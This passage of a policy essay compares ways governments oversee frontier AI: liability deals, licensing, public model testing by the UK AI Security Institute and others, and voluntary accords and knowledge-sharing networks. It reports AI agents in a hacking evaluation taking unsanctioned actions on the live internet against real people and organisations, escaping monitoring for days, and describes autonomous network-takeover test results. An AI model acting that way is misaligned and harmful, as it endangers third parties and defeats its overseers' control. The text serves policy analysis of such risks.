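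Capture, in which a regulator or verifier comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to prevent in a small industry. A verifier with three or four possible clients depends heavily on each one's fees, and its staff may hope to work for a developer later. Public agencies have the same problem with staff, but not with fees. Ball's political doubts about a single agency are fair here too, because a company that captures the only regulator has captured all the oversight, whereas it would have to win over several verifiers one by one.

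The remaining objection is that developers opt in to gain protection from lawsuits, which is valuable only if lawsuits are a real threat. If courts seldom hold developers responsible for what their customers do, few developers will pay for a certificate. If courts often do, the certificate removes a strong reason to be careful and leaves some victims able to sue only a criminal who has no money. The scheme works best between these cases, when liability is uncertain enough that companies will accept real scrutiny to avoid it.

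Dario Amodei's November 2026 outline for federal legislation takes the opposite approach to liability. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that public agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, and that developers would remain liable even if they met every requirement. When testing is compulsory, legislators don't need to offer developers legal protection in exchange for their consent, so Ball's bargain is more attractive to a legislature that can't pass a compulsory rule.

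### For and against a licence

The case for licensing has come partly from companies that would need a licence. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a United States Senate committee an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. The same year, Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences in *Frontier AI Regulation* as one way to secure compliance, alongside giving supervisory authorities enforcement powers. They worried that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and can spread widely once a model is released, and both are reasons to check a model beforehand.

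*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards. This power is a veto rather than a licence if the developer may go ahead until somebody objects.

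He also suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. A waiting period gives some of the benefit of a licence but demands much less of the regulator, which needs to know only when training ended and when that use began. The wait allows time for tests, but the company need not act on the results unless another rule requires it.

Some politicians think these measures are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Casar's demand to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build such AI first.

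Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing AI models would concentrate power in the few companies able to obtain a licence and shut out the open development that helps society defend itself. Ball objects that a central office would be too slow. President Donald Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up.

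Howard's point is strongest against a broad licence. A rule that covered only companies spending billions on a training run would not affect a university laboratory or a start-up, at least at first. It would still protect those companies from a newcomer that could fund such a run but lacked the lawyers to handle compliance. The warning about China applies to any rule that slows developers down, including a company's own, and how serious it is depends on how far ahead American developers are and how long approval takes.

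The most difficult objection to licensing is that the licensing office would have to rule on questions that developers themselves answer with little confidence, such as whether a model has begun to automate AI research. An office that can't judge will either approve everything or hold everything back, and it is more likely to approve everything when the applicant has the better experts. A licence makes more sense for a narrow danger with a fairly clear test, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, than for advanced AI in general. For other dangers, a compliance duty, backed by a power to order a model's withdrawal, is probably better, provided the regulator can act within days.

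Neither is close in Washington. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's ideas have been received coolly outside his own company.

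### How to tell when regulation is failing

A duty without inspectors can seem to work for years because nobody finds the breaches. One warning sign is a regulator learning about incidents from the newspapers, which Virkkunen admitted in November had happened to the Commission. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says that companies had filed incident reports but sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The law would have to require better monitoring inside the company, and somebody able to check it, because a bigger fine for failing to report would not fix that problem.

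The Commission has taken some steps to gather its own information. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a tool that lets whistleblowers submit reports anonymously. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain about that developer through a separate channel. They may notice faults early, but they may be reluctant to complain about their main supplier.

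Paper compliance is harder to spot because the documents are all in order. Under SB 53, a developer could write an undemanding framework, follow it and never break the law. It could also weaken the framework before a difficult release, as long as it published its reasons within 30 days. An inspector should therefore ask for a record of refusals, as with self-governance, and of any safeguards the developer added after a test.

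Thresholds fail as the technology changes, and can end up covering too much or too little. Ball observes that today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies that may struggle to comply. Dangerous models can also fall below the threshold as algorithms become more efficient. Ball puts the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency at around 400%. If that means a fivefold gain, an ability that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take 2 × 10^24 next year and 4 × 10^23 the year after, far below the European threshold.

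Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it work longer on each question or try many answers. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that would normally need 10^26 operations in training but might need only 10^24 if the developer uses more computing power when the model runs. The thresholds in the AI Act and the revoked 2023 US executive order count only the operations used in training.

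The AI Act offers a partial remedy by letting the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. But the Commission has to notice such a model first. A regulator should therefore also test some models just below the threshold, and treat it as a warning if they perform as well as models above it.

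## The provision mode: public evaluation, computing power and research funding

In the provision mode, a government supplies services and resources. It can find out what an AI model can do, even without legal power over the developer, by hiring engineers, buying them computing time and offering the developer a free test. It can also lend computers to outside researchers or pay for their work.

### Why a government would test models itself

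Information about a dangerous model is close to what economists call a public good. If a hospital learns that new models can break into poorly protected networks, others can still use that knowledge, and nobody can charge for it after publication. A developer that runs the test bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it will probably test less than society would like. This argument applies only if somebody publishes the result, since a test whose findings go only to the developer is closer to free consultancy.

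Developers also have a stake in the result, so they may play down the dangers or exaggerate them to make their models seem formidable. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, people disagreed about how far the model had advanced in hacking. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that governments thought they needed independent verification. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was well placed to provide it because it had been running the same hacking tests on models since 2023.

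Some tests also require secret information that a state won't share with a company. For example, an evaluator may need it to judge whether a model's advice on a biological weapon would work. AISI works with the national security community, as a minister confirmed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Access to secret information is the best reason for public employees to do the testing. A government could deal with the cost and the conflict of interest by paying a private laboratory and publishing its results, but it would be much more reluctant to share its secrets with that laboratory.

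### A public evaluation, step by step

AISI's job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Kyle (2025), then Britain's science secretary, said it focused on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. DSIT, the department then responsible for AISI, reports in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The government gave AISI £240 million in its 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. A further £120 million followed in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

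AISI has agreements with the major frontier developers that let it test models before release, but they are voluntary. A developer can refuse access, and its home government may press it to do so. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. That month AISI published a letter saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all.

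AISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) promises that AISI will test models from any country, open or closed. But without the developer's help, AISI can download an open model only after its release, when it is too late to recommend holding the model back.

The institute then designs the test, and the developer has little say because it can't veto questions it hasn't seen. Keeping the questions secret also makes the result more reliable, since a model trained on them may score well without having the ability they are meant to measure. The main obstacle may be within government, if a security agency won't release the classified knowledge that a good test needs.

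During the runs, the developer can refuse to switch off its safety filters or withdraw the model. Tests with the filters on measure the product that customers will use, while tests with them off show what the model could do for someone who got around the filters or stole the weights. The developer also chooses which version to supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the earlier of two versions of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the later one was much stronger. The institute can stop the runs at any time.

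AISI can then report its findings to the developer, which may fix the model, delay its release or do nothing. It can also help others use the findings by working with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security.

Finally, the institute or its ministers may decide not to publish a finding, and a developer may insist on limits on publication in the access agreement to protect its trade secrets. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon would help other people build one.

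### From three attempts to six

AISI's best-known test simulates an attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

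AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second network, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself that Mythos Preview improved. If the two versions were equally good and chance alone divided their nine successes between them, a gap of at least three would still appear about 37% of the time. The result on the second network makes an improvement much more likely.

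Such a number lets a government compare models on the same task and see whether they can carry out a whole attack or only isolated parts of one. It also gives officials a reason to warn organisations with weak security, which AISI advised to install updates, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs. The May result shows that one test per named model isn't enough, because a later version can perform quite differently, so an access agreement should cover new versions.

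A series of tests can also show how fast the danger is growing. In February 2026, AISI used a separate set of shorter hacking tasks to estimate that the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had put the doubling time at eight months. A government that reviews its cyber defences once a year would rely on an old estimate for most of that year.

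But the simulated network has no defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. The test may also understate what a determined attacker could do, since AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and the results were still improving at that limit. The danger might be lower than the score suggests for a bank and higher for a small company with old software.

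The success rate is also not enough to decide whether to release the model, because nobody has shown that three successes in ten are acceptable and six are not. A developer's safety framework or a law has to set that limit, and AISI can only help to show whether a model has reached it.

### A test that created risks of its own

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in 10 of these runs, agents (models working by themselves over many steps) took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. The most serious attempts failed and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

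Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left behind.

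AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

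The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI has since promised changes that belong to the internal mode: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and better checks that its tasks are solvable.

The incident is good evidence that provision can create risk. Public tests are informative because testers have deep access to the model, but this also means that public employees are operating a dangerous model without its usual protections. A government that runs these tests therefore needs someone to oversee the testers. AISI investigated itself and plans an outside review by METR, though they had not agreed on the review's scope when AISI published its account. The 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National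 Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit should have the power to investigate AISI as well as companies.

### The American and Australian institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assesses the safety of new models. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. The government hired and fired one director within days in April. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director.

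CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began to ask why. Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with the company Scale AI. The questions, which have both harmless and dangerous uses, test how much a model helps and whether it recognises the danger. Scale tried them on about 30 models, which were right about half the time. The best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

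NIST has a separate programme that will grade models on data available nowhere else (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The White House also finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But it did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*), so outsiders who hear that a model has passed can't tell what it was tested on.

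In May 2026, Australia's AI Safety Institute agreed with AISI to collaborate on best practices in evaluation and share research findings. Australia can therefore benefit from tests it doesn't run, at a lower cost than building a full testing laboratory. The arrangement is fragile, though, because AISI can't share findings on models it hasn't received.

| Institute | Mandate | Access | Output in 2026 |
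|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | AI risks with security implications | Voluntary agreements with the major developers, which are mostly American | Published test results and an account of its own incident |
| US CAISSI | Safety of new AI models | Voluntary, but the main developers are under American jurisdiction | A chemistry test with Scale AI; its own reports have stopped |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | AI risks, for the Australian government | Research findings shared with AISI | Joint work with AISI on evaluation |

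Britain has the money and staff but no major developer of its own. The developers are in the United States, which spends little on its centre. If the reports about the White House's request are right, the American government can also limit what British testers see, however much Britain spends.

### Computing power and research grants

Studying a large model requires computers that few universities can afford. The British government opened a public supercomputer for AI, Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol in July 2025. In its 2025 spending review, the government promised a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the national pool of such machines. It also promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

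These sums are a poor measure of support for safety, because the same machines serve every kind of science and can also help people build more capable models. The number of computing hours that go to safety research would be a better measure. The government could reserve some hours for that purpose, or offer them on condition that researchers publish their test methods. Its £1.1 billion AI hardware plan, which a minister cited in the House of Lords according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is even less related to safety, since it aims to make Britain less dependent on foreign technology.

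Grants for safety research are much smaller. AISI's Challenge Fund has £5 million for work on AI security and pays up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That would fund 25 projects at the maximum grant. Small grants can still be worthwhile if they pay for test methods that AISI and others can reuse.

The largest recent sum for a single danger is £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, announced in October 2026. Of this, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million is for wider surveillance and medical countermeasures.

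HM Treasury adds that OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The companies are providing a resource to the government, and their contribution could be twice the public one. The conflict of interest is limited as long as the laboratory studies biological threats. It would be serious if the laboratory also judged whether those companies' models were safe, or if AISI came to depend on similar gifts.

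### Judging a public evaluator

The timing of a test matters first, because a finding that arrives after release can't stop the release. A minister told the Lords in June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to both of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, before release. But a test that ends the evening before a launch leaves the developer little time to fix anything. A model can also do damage before its release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, so testing of the most capable models should start before employees use them widely.

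An evaluator's level of access determines what its tests can find. It should have the latest version of the model, be able to switch off the filters and have enough computing time to draw out the model's full ability. AISI's access has often been good on these points. But testing a model reveals little about whether the company's staff follow its safety rules. METR's access to Anthropic's records and employees is better suited to checking that.

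A public evaluator must also be independent of both developers and politicians. In 2025 the UK government planned to make AISI an arm's-length body, according to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025). In July 2026 it instead announced that responsibility for AISI would pass to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. In the United States, officials recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

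Being close to the centre of government can bring an evaluator more money and attention, as some defenders of the American arrangement argue, but it also makes it easier for politicians to suppress or soften findings they dislike. AISI's account of its July test is encouraging because the institute published something embarrassing to itself. It would be harder to publish a finding that embarrassed a minister or a company the government was courting.

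Whether a test changes a decision is the most important question and the hardest to answer. AISI's two reports on Mythos Preview contain scores and advice but don't mention any decision that Anthropic made because of them. Anthropic did restrict the later version to participants in the Project Glasswing programme. A public test could inform that sort of decision, but the restriction alone doesn't show that AISI's test influenced it. Developers could settle this with little effort by publishing a short reply to each public evaluation, listing what they changed and what they decided not to change.

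### Is voluntary access enough?

In May 2026 a member of the House of Commons asked whether relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient, and called for enforceable international standards. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that existing rules apply to AI at the point of use and that the government had taken new powers over chatbots. This doesn't really answer the question, because rules that apply only once somebody is using a model don't give AISI the right to see it beforehand.

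The better defence of voluntary access is its record. AISI tested Mythos without any power to demand access, when the European Commission had failed to get it. A developer that trusts a tester may also do more than a law requires, such as switching off its filters, supplying an early version or explaining an odd result, whereas a company acting under compulsion may do only the minimum.

Voluntary evaluation is weak because a developer with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that Americans shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith alone, without verifiable evidence. A voluntary system provides such evidence only for the models developers choose to share. A country can also lose access it already has. Narayan was confident that Britain would be able to test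 the latest models, but he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A British law could forbid the sale of untested frontier models in Britain. That would give AISI some leverage over companies that want British customers, but none over a model that an American developer uses only internally. If the White House forbade the developer to share a model, the law would only keep that model off the British market. The law still seems worth having as a fallback, provided AISI keeps the voluntary agreements that give it earlier and deeper access.

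Compulsory testing would achieve much more in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based and the government could get access to their unreleased models. But a centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director could not carry out the tests properly, so Congress would have to fund the testing before making it compulsory.

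## The enabling mode: persuasion, convening and the brokering of knowledge

A government with no law to enforce and no engineers to test a model can still talk to developers. The governments that Kern and Alber studied enabled others in three different ways. They persuaded businesses and residents to act. They convened investors, companies and officials to agree on joint projects. They also brokered knowledge by collecting examples of good practice and passing them on to towns that had none.

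Persuasion suits an actor who knows what to do but hasn't decided to do it. Convening suits actors who are willing but need to act in the same way. Brokering knowledge suits an actor who is willing but doesn't know how. A government that misreads the problem wastes its effort, for example by sending a guidebook to a company that already understands the danger but prefers to sell the model anyway.

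### A promise with dates

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (His administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page text with four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as help with chemical weapons, and to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

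Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards, but until they agree, two companies could both comply even if their auditors asked quite different questions. A company that walks away faces no legal sanction, so the government's role is enabling.

The main result so far is a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the signatories, with SpaceX now listed instead of xAI, met on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee review their compliance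 by then. This wording is weaker than what they accepted for the auditor, although the committee is the only one of the four layers above the company's management.

None of these deadlines has passed, so it is too early to judge whether the companies will meet them. Before they signed, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's foundation had a safety committee. Hiring an auditor would be better evidence that persuasion worked at a company that had made no such promise. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its report is due around the beginning of February, just after the last of these deadlines, and would be a natural place to say who met them.

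### Ten members and a common method

Governments also convene one another. In November 2024 a group of them set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links the public bodies that test and study AI models. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to its founding *Mission Statement*, the network aims to align its members' research, testing and guidance, and to help countries at all stages of development share the benefits of AI.

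In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its co-ordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", and the work now centres on measuring what models can do. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

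Institutes need to agree on how to measure because two of them can test the same model and get different results. One may allow the model more computing time, or give credit for half-finished answers. Officials in Nairobi can use a finding from London only if they know how the testers got it.

The network published a first list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, and in July it completed its first guidance document, for third-party evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice, which is that evaluators should define the purpose of a test before choosing the questions, make their settings and scoring comparable with others', work in several rounds to draw out a model's full ability, and keep proper logs.

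The members don't all want the same thing from the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American centre takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that it will advocate for US interests. Governments with such different aims can still agree on how to log a test, but they would find it much harder to agree on which results should keep a model off the market. The guidance that AISI summarises doesn't address that question.

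AISI's announcement names no evaluator that has changed its methods because of the guidance, though July would have been early for such changes. Anyone can check later whether evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research report their settings and scoring as the guidance recommends.

### How a broker works

Brokering knowledge has five steps, and the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks, illustrates the first four. The first step is to collect what different people know. The report's second edition brought together more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

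The broker then checks the material, because people who can't judge a claim themselves will rely on the broker. An advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations backs the report, which makes it harder for one government to dismiss the findings as another's propaganda.

Brokering knowledge also involves translation, because developers describe their safety frameworks in different terms, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Amazon's Critical Capability Thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the frameworks side by side and explains that many of their measures are "if-then commitments", in which a developer commits to a defined response if a model reaches a defined ability. A minister who has never read a framework can then ask any developer which abilities trigger a response and what that response is.

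The broker has to pass on the result while it is still useful. Bengio's team published its yearly report in early February 2026, shortly before a summit in India where ministers would discuss AI. But a yearly report goes out of date quickly. The British institute estimated that same month that the length of hacking task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold between editions.

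Brokers often neglect the last step, which is to learn whether anyone used the knowledge. The chair's office announced before the summit in India that the findings would inform the discussions there, but that announcement can't show whether they did. The French evaluation institute, in a paper that AISI describes, recommends settling before a test which decision the result should inform, who will make it and what result would change it. The advice would work just as well for a report, since its writers would then know whom to ask whether the findings were used.

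### Why developers keep things to themselves

Some of the most useful knowledge is inside companies. Suppose a developer discovers a way to get past its model's safeguards and suspects that the same method works on its competitors' models. Warning them would make everyone safer, but the developer has at least three reasons to keep quiet. The details might reveal how it built the model, which is a trade secret. A written description of the flaw could become evidence against it in a lawsuit. And competition authorities may suspect collusion when rivals meet to discuss their products, especially if they agree to delay a release.

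A broker can make sharing safer. It can remove the company's name and any details of the model's design, so that others learn about the trick without learning about the model, and it can keep prices and release dates out of the discussion. It can also give its warnings only to companies that supply some of their own, so that a developer gets something back for the risk it takes. A broker cannot protect companies from lawsuits, because only a legislature can grant that protection.

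The Canadian institute, which also wrote a paper for the network, argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and methods of a test but withhold sensitive details, such as data on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. The same rule would suit exchanges between companies, except that the broker has to tell competitors more than it tells the public, because they need to know how a safeguard was bypassed to defend against the same method.

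The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association, does some of this work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence of information sharing at 16 AI companies up to the end of 2024. All 16 belonged to a US government consortium, but it wasn't clear that members shared information about risks there. Only seven belonged to a body that did, which for most of them was the Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for giving the government non-public information.

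A company's membership in a forum is therefore poor evidence that it shares anything there. Even the figure of seven only counts companies that have a channel for warnings. It doesn't show whether a warning ever led another developer to fix a model.

The GovAI Coalition has an easier task, because its members have little to hide from one another. The city of San José launched it for government agencies, and it supplies policy templates and other resources for using AI responsibly. A small town without a lawyer who understands the technology can start from a template and change what doesn't fit. Demand for such help seems considerable. *Subnational Practices in AI Policy* (Klaus and Polsky, 2023) cites a survey in which 69% of cities were already exploring or testing AI.

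*How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI* (Liu, 2026) reviewed 24 policy documents from major American cities and found large differences between them. Only seven explicitly prohibited any uses of AI. San José forbids emotion analysis and social scoring, among other things, while Nashville broadly bans fully automated decisions that may substantially affect residents. Liu doesn't count how many of the cities started from the coalition's templates, but a researcher could find out by comparing the texts. Copied passages would show that a city had used the template, though not that its staff follow the policy.

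### Pioneers and passive members

Kern and Alber found that city climate networks were mostly "networks of pioneers for pioneers". Active members exchanged ideas with one another, but passive members were hard to reach, especially in large networks. The table compares the five AI bodies on membership, output and evidence of use.

| Body | Members | Output | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six large AI companies | Four layers of control, with dates | None due before 31 December 2026 |
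| International network of institutes | Nine countries and the European Union | Agreed practices and a guidance document | None in AISI's July announcement |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts; panel nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations | A yearly report | A stated intention to inform a summit |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers at the end of 2024 | Technical reports and information sharing | Members keep more of their promises, for unclear reasons |
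| GovAI Coalition | Government agencies | Policy templates | No count in Liu's review |

The Forum fits the pattern best. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on how well they had kept their promises to the White House, and the six Forum members took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten. The accord's signatories are large companies too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller laboratories were unhappy when the White House discussed the oversight of frontier models with leading developers in August. The network of institutes is more mixed, since its members include Kenya as well as Britain and the United States, and the Safety Report has the widest participation of all.

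Admitting more members doesn't solve the problem of passive ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework by late 2025.

Having only pioneers as members may be less of a problem for a club in AI than in climate policy. The cities keenest to act on climate produce only a small share of the world's emissions, while the largest AI developers build many of the most dangerous models. If six of these companies actually warned one another about new dangers, they would cover a good part of the problem. But a developer outside the club with a similarly capable model would not get the warnings, and might need them most.

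Kern and Alber suggest tiered membership as a remedy. Energiestadt Schweiz, a Swiss network, has certified more than 160 municipalities but also admits towns that can't yet meet its standard. An AI forum could do the same for small developers. It would have to assign tiers by what a company's models can do, since a large developer allowed to choose might pick the tier with the fewest duties.

### Did anyone act differently?

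Judging an attempt at enabling requires asking whether anyone acted differently afterwards, and then whether they would have done so anyway. The 2025 study by Wang and colleagues is a careful attempt to answer the first question. It covers 16 companies that each accepted eight commitments to the White House in 2023 or 2024, on matters such as outside testing, protecting model weights and public reporting. The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two researchers independently scored every company on its own published documents. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

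The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. On most points the companies hadn't promised to publish anything, so the scores may understate what they did. Other features of the study inflate the scores. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made pictures and sound although their models produce neither. The automated part of the search also covered everything since the start of 2023, so a company could get credit for something it did before it signed.

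The study can't answer the second question, because all 16 companies had signed, leaving no comparison group. On its most successful indicator, every company reported what its models can do, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. A company selling a model would describe its abilities even without a president's request.

The Forum members' lead is hard to interpret for the same reason. The four founders set up the Forum in the same month that they made their promises, so there is no earlier period for comparison. The Forum's technical reports, which it wrote partly to help members keep such commitments, may have contributed to the lead, or rich companies with large safety teams may be more likely both to join a forum and to publish documents.

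The effect of the Seoul promise is slightly easier to guess. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the promise drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, so it deserves no credit for those three. If no other signatory had a framework at the time, 17 companies remained, and nine of them later published one. Nine new frameworks would be a real achievement for a promise without sanctions. But some of the nine may have been preparing for laws they expected in Europe or California, in which case part of the credit belongs to the regulatory mode.

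Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making a promise, companies report what they did to keep it, and especially what they would not have done otherwise. For the accord, that would mean a report at the end of March 2027. A company's own account of what it would otherwise have done is weak evidence, but outsiders could at least check it against the company's earlier plans.

### A substitute for law, or a draft of it?

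Governments can also use the enabling mode to avoid passing a law. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. Legislators who believe somebody has dealt with a problem have less reason to spend time on it.

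Climate policy shows how long governance can remain voluntary. Almost 20 years after the first cities began to act, Kern and Alber reported that local climate policy was still voluntary in most countries. Many towns had done nothing, or only what saved them money. Even in Sweden, no more than 30% of local authorities had set targets close to the national or regional ones.

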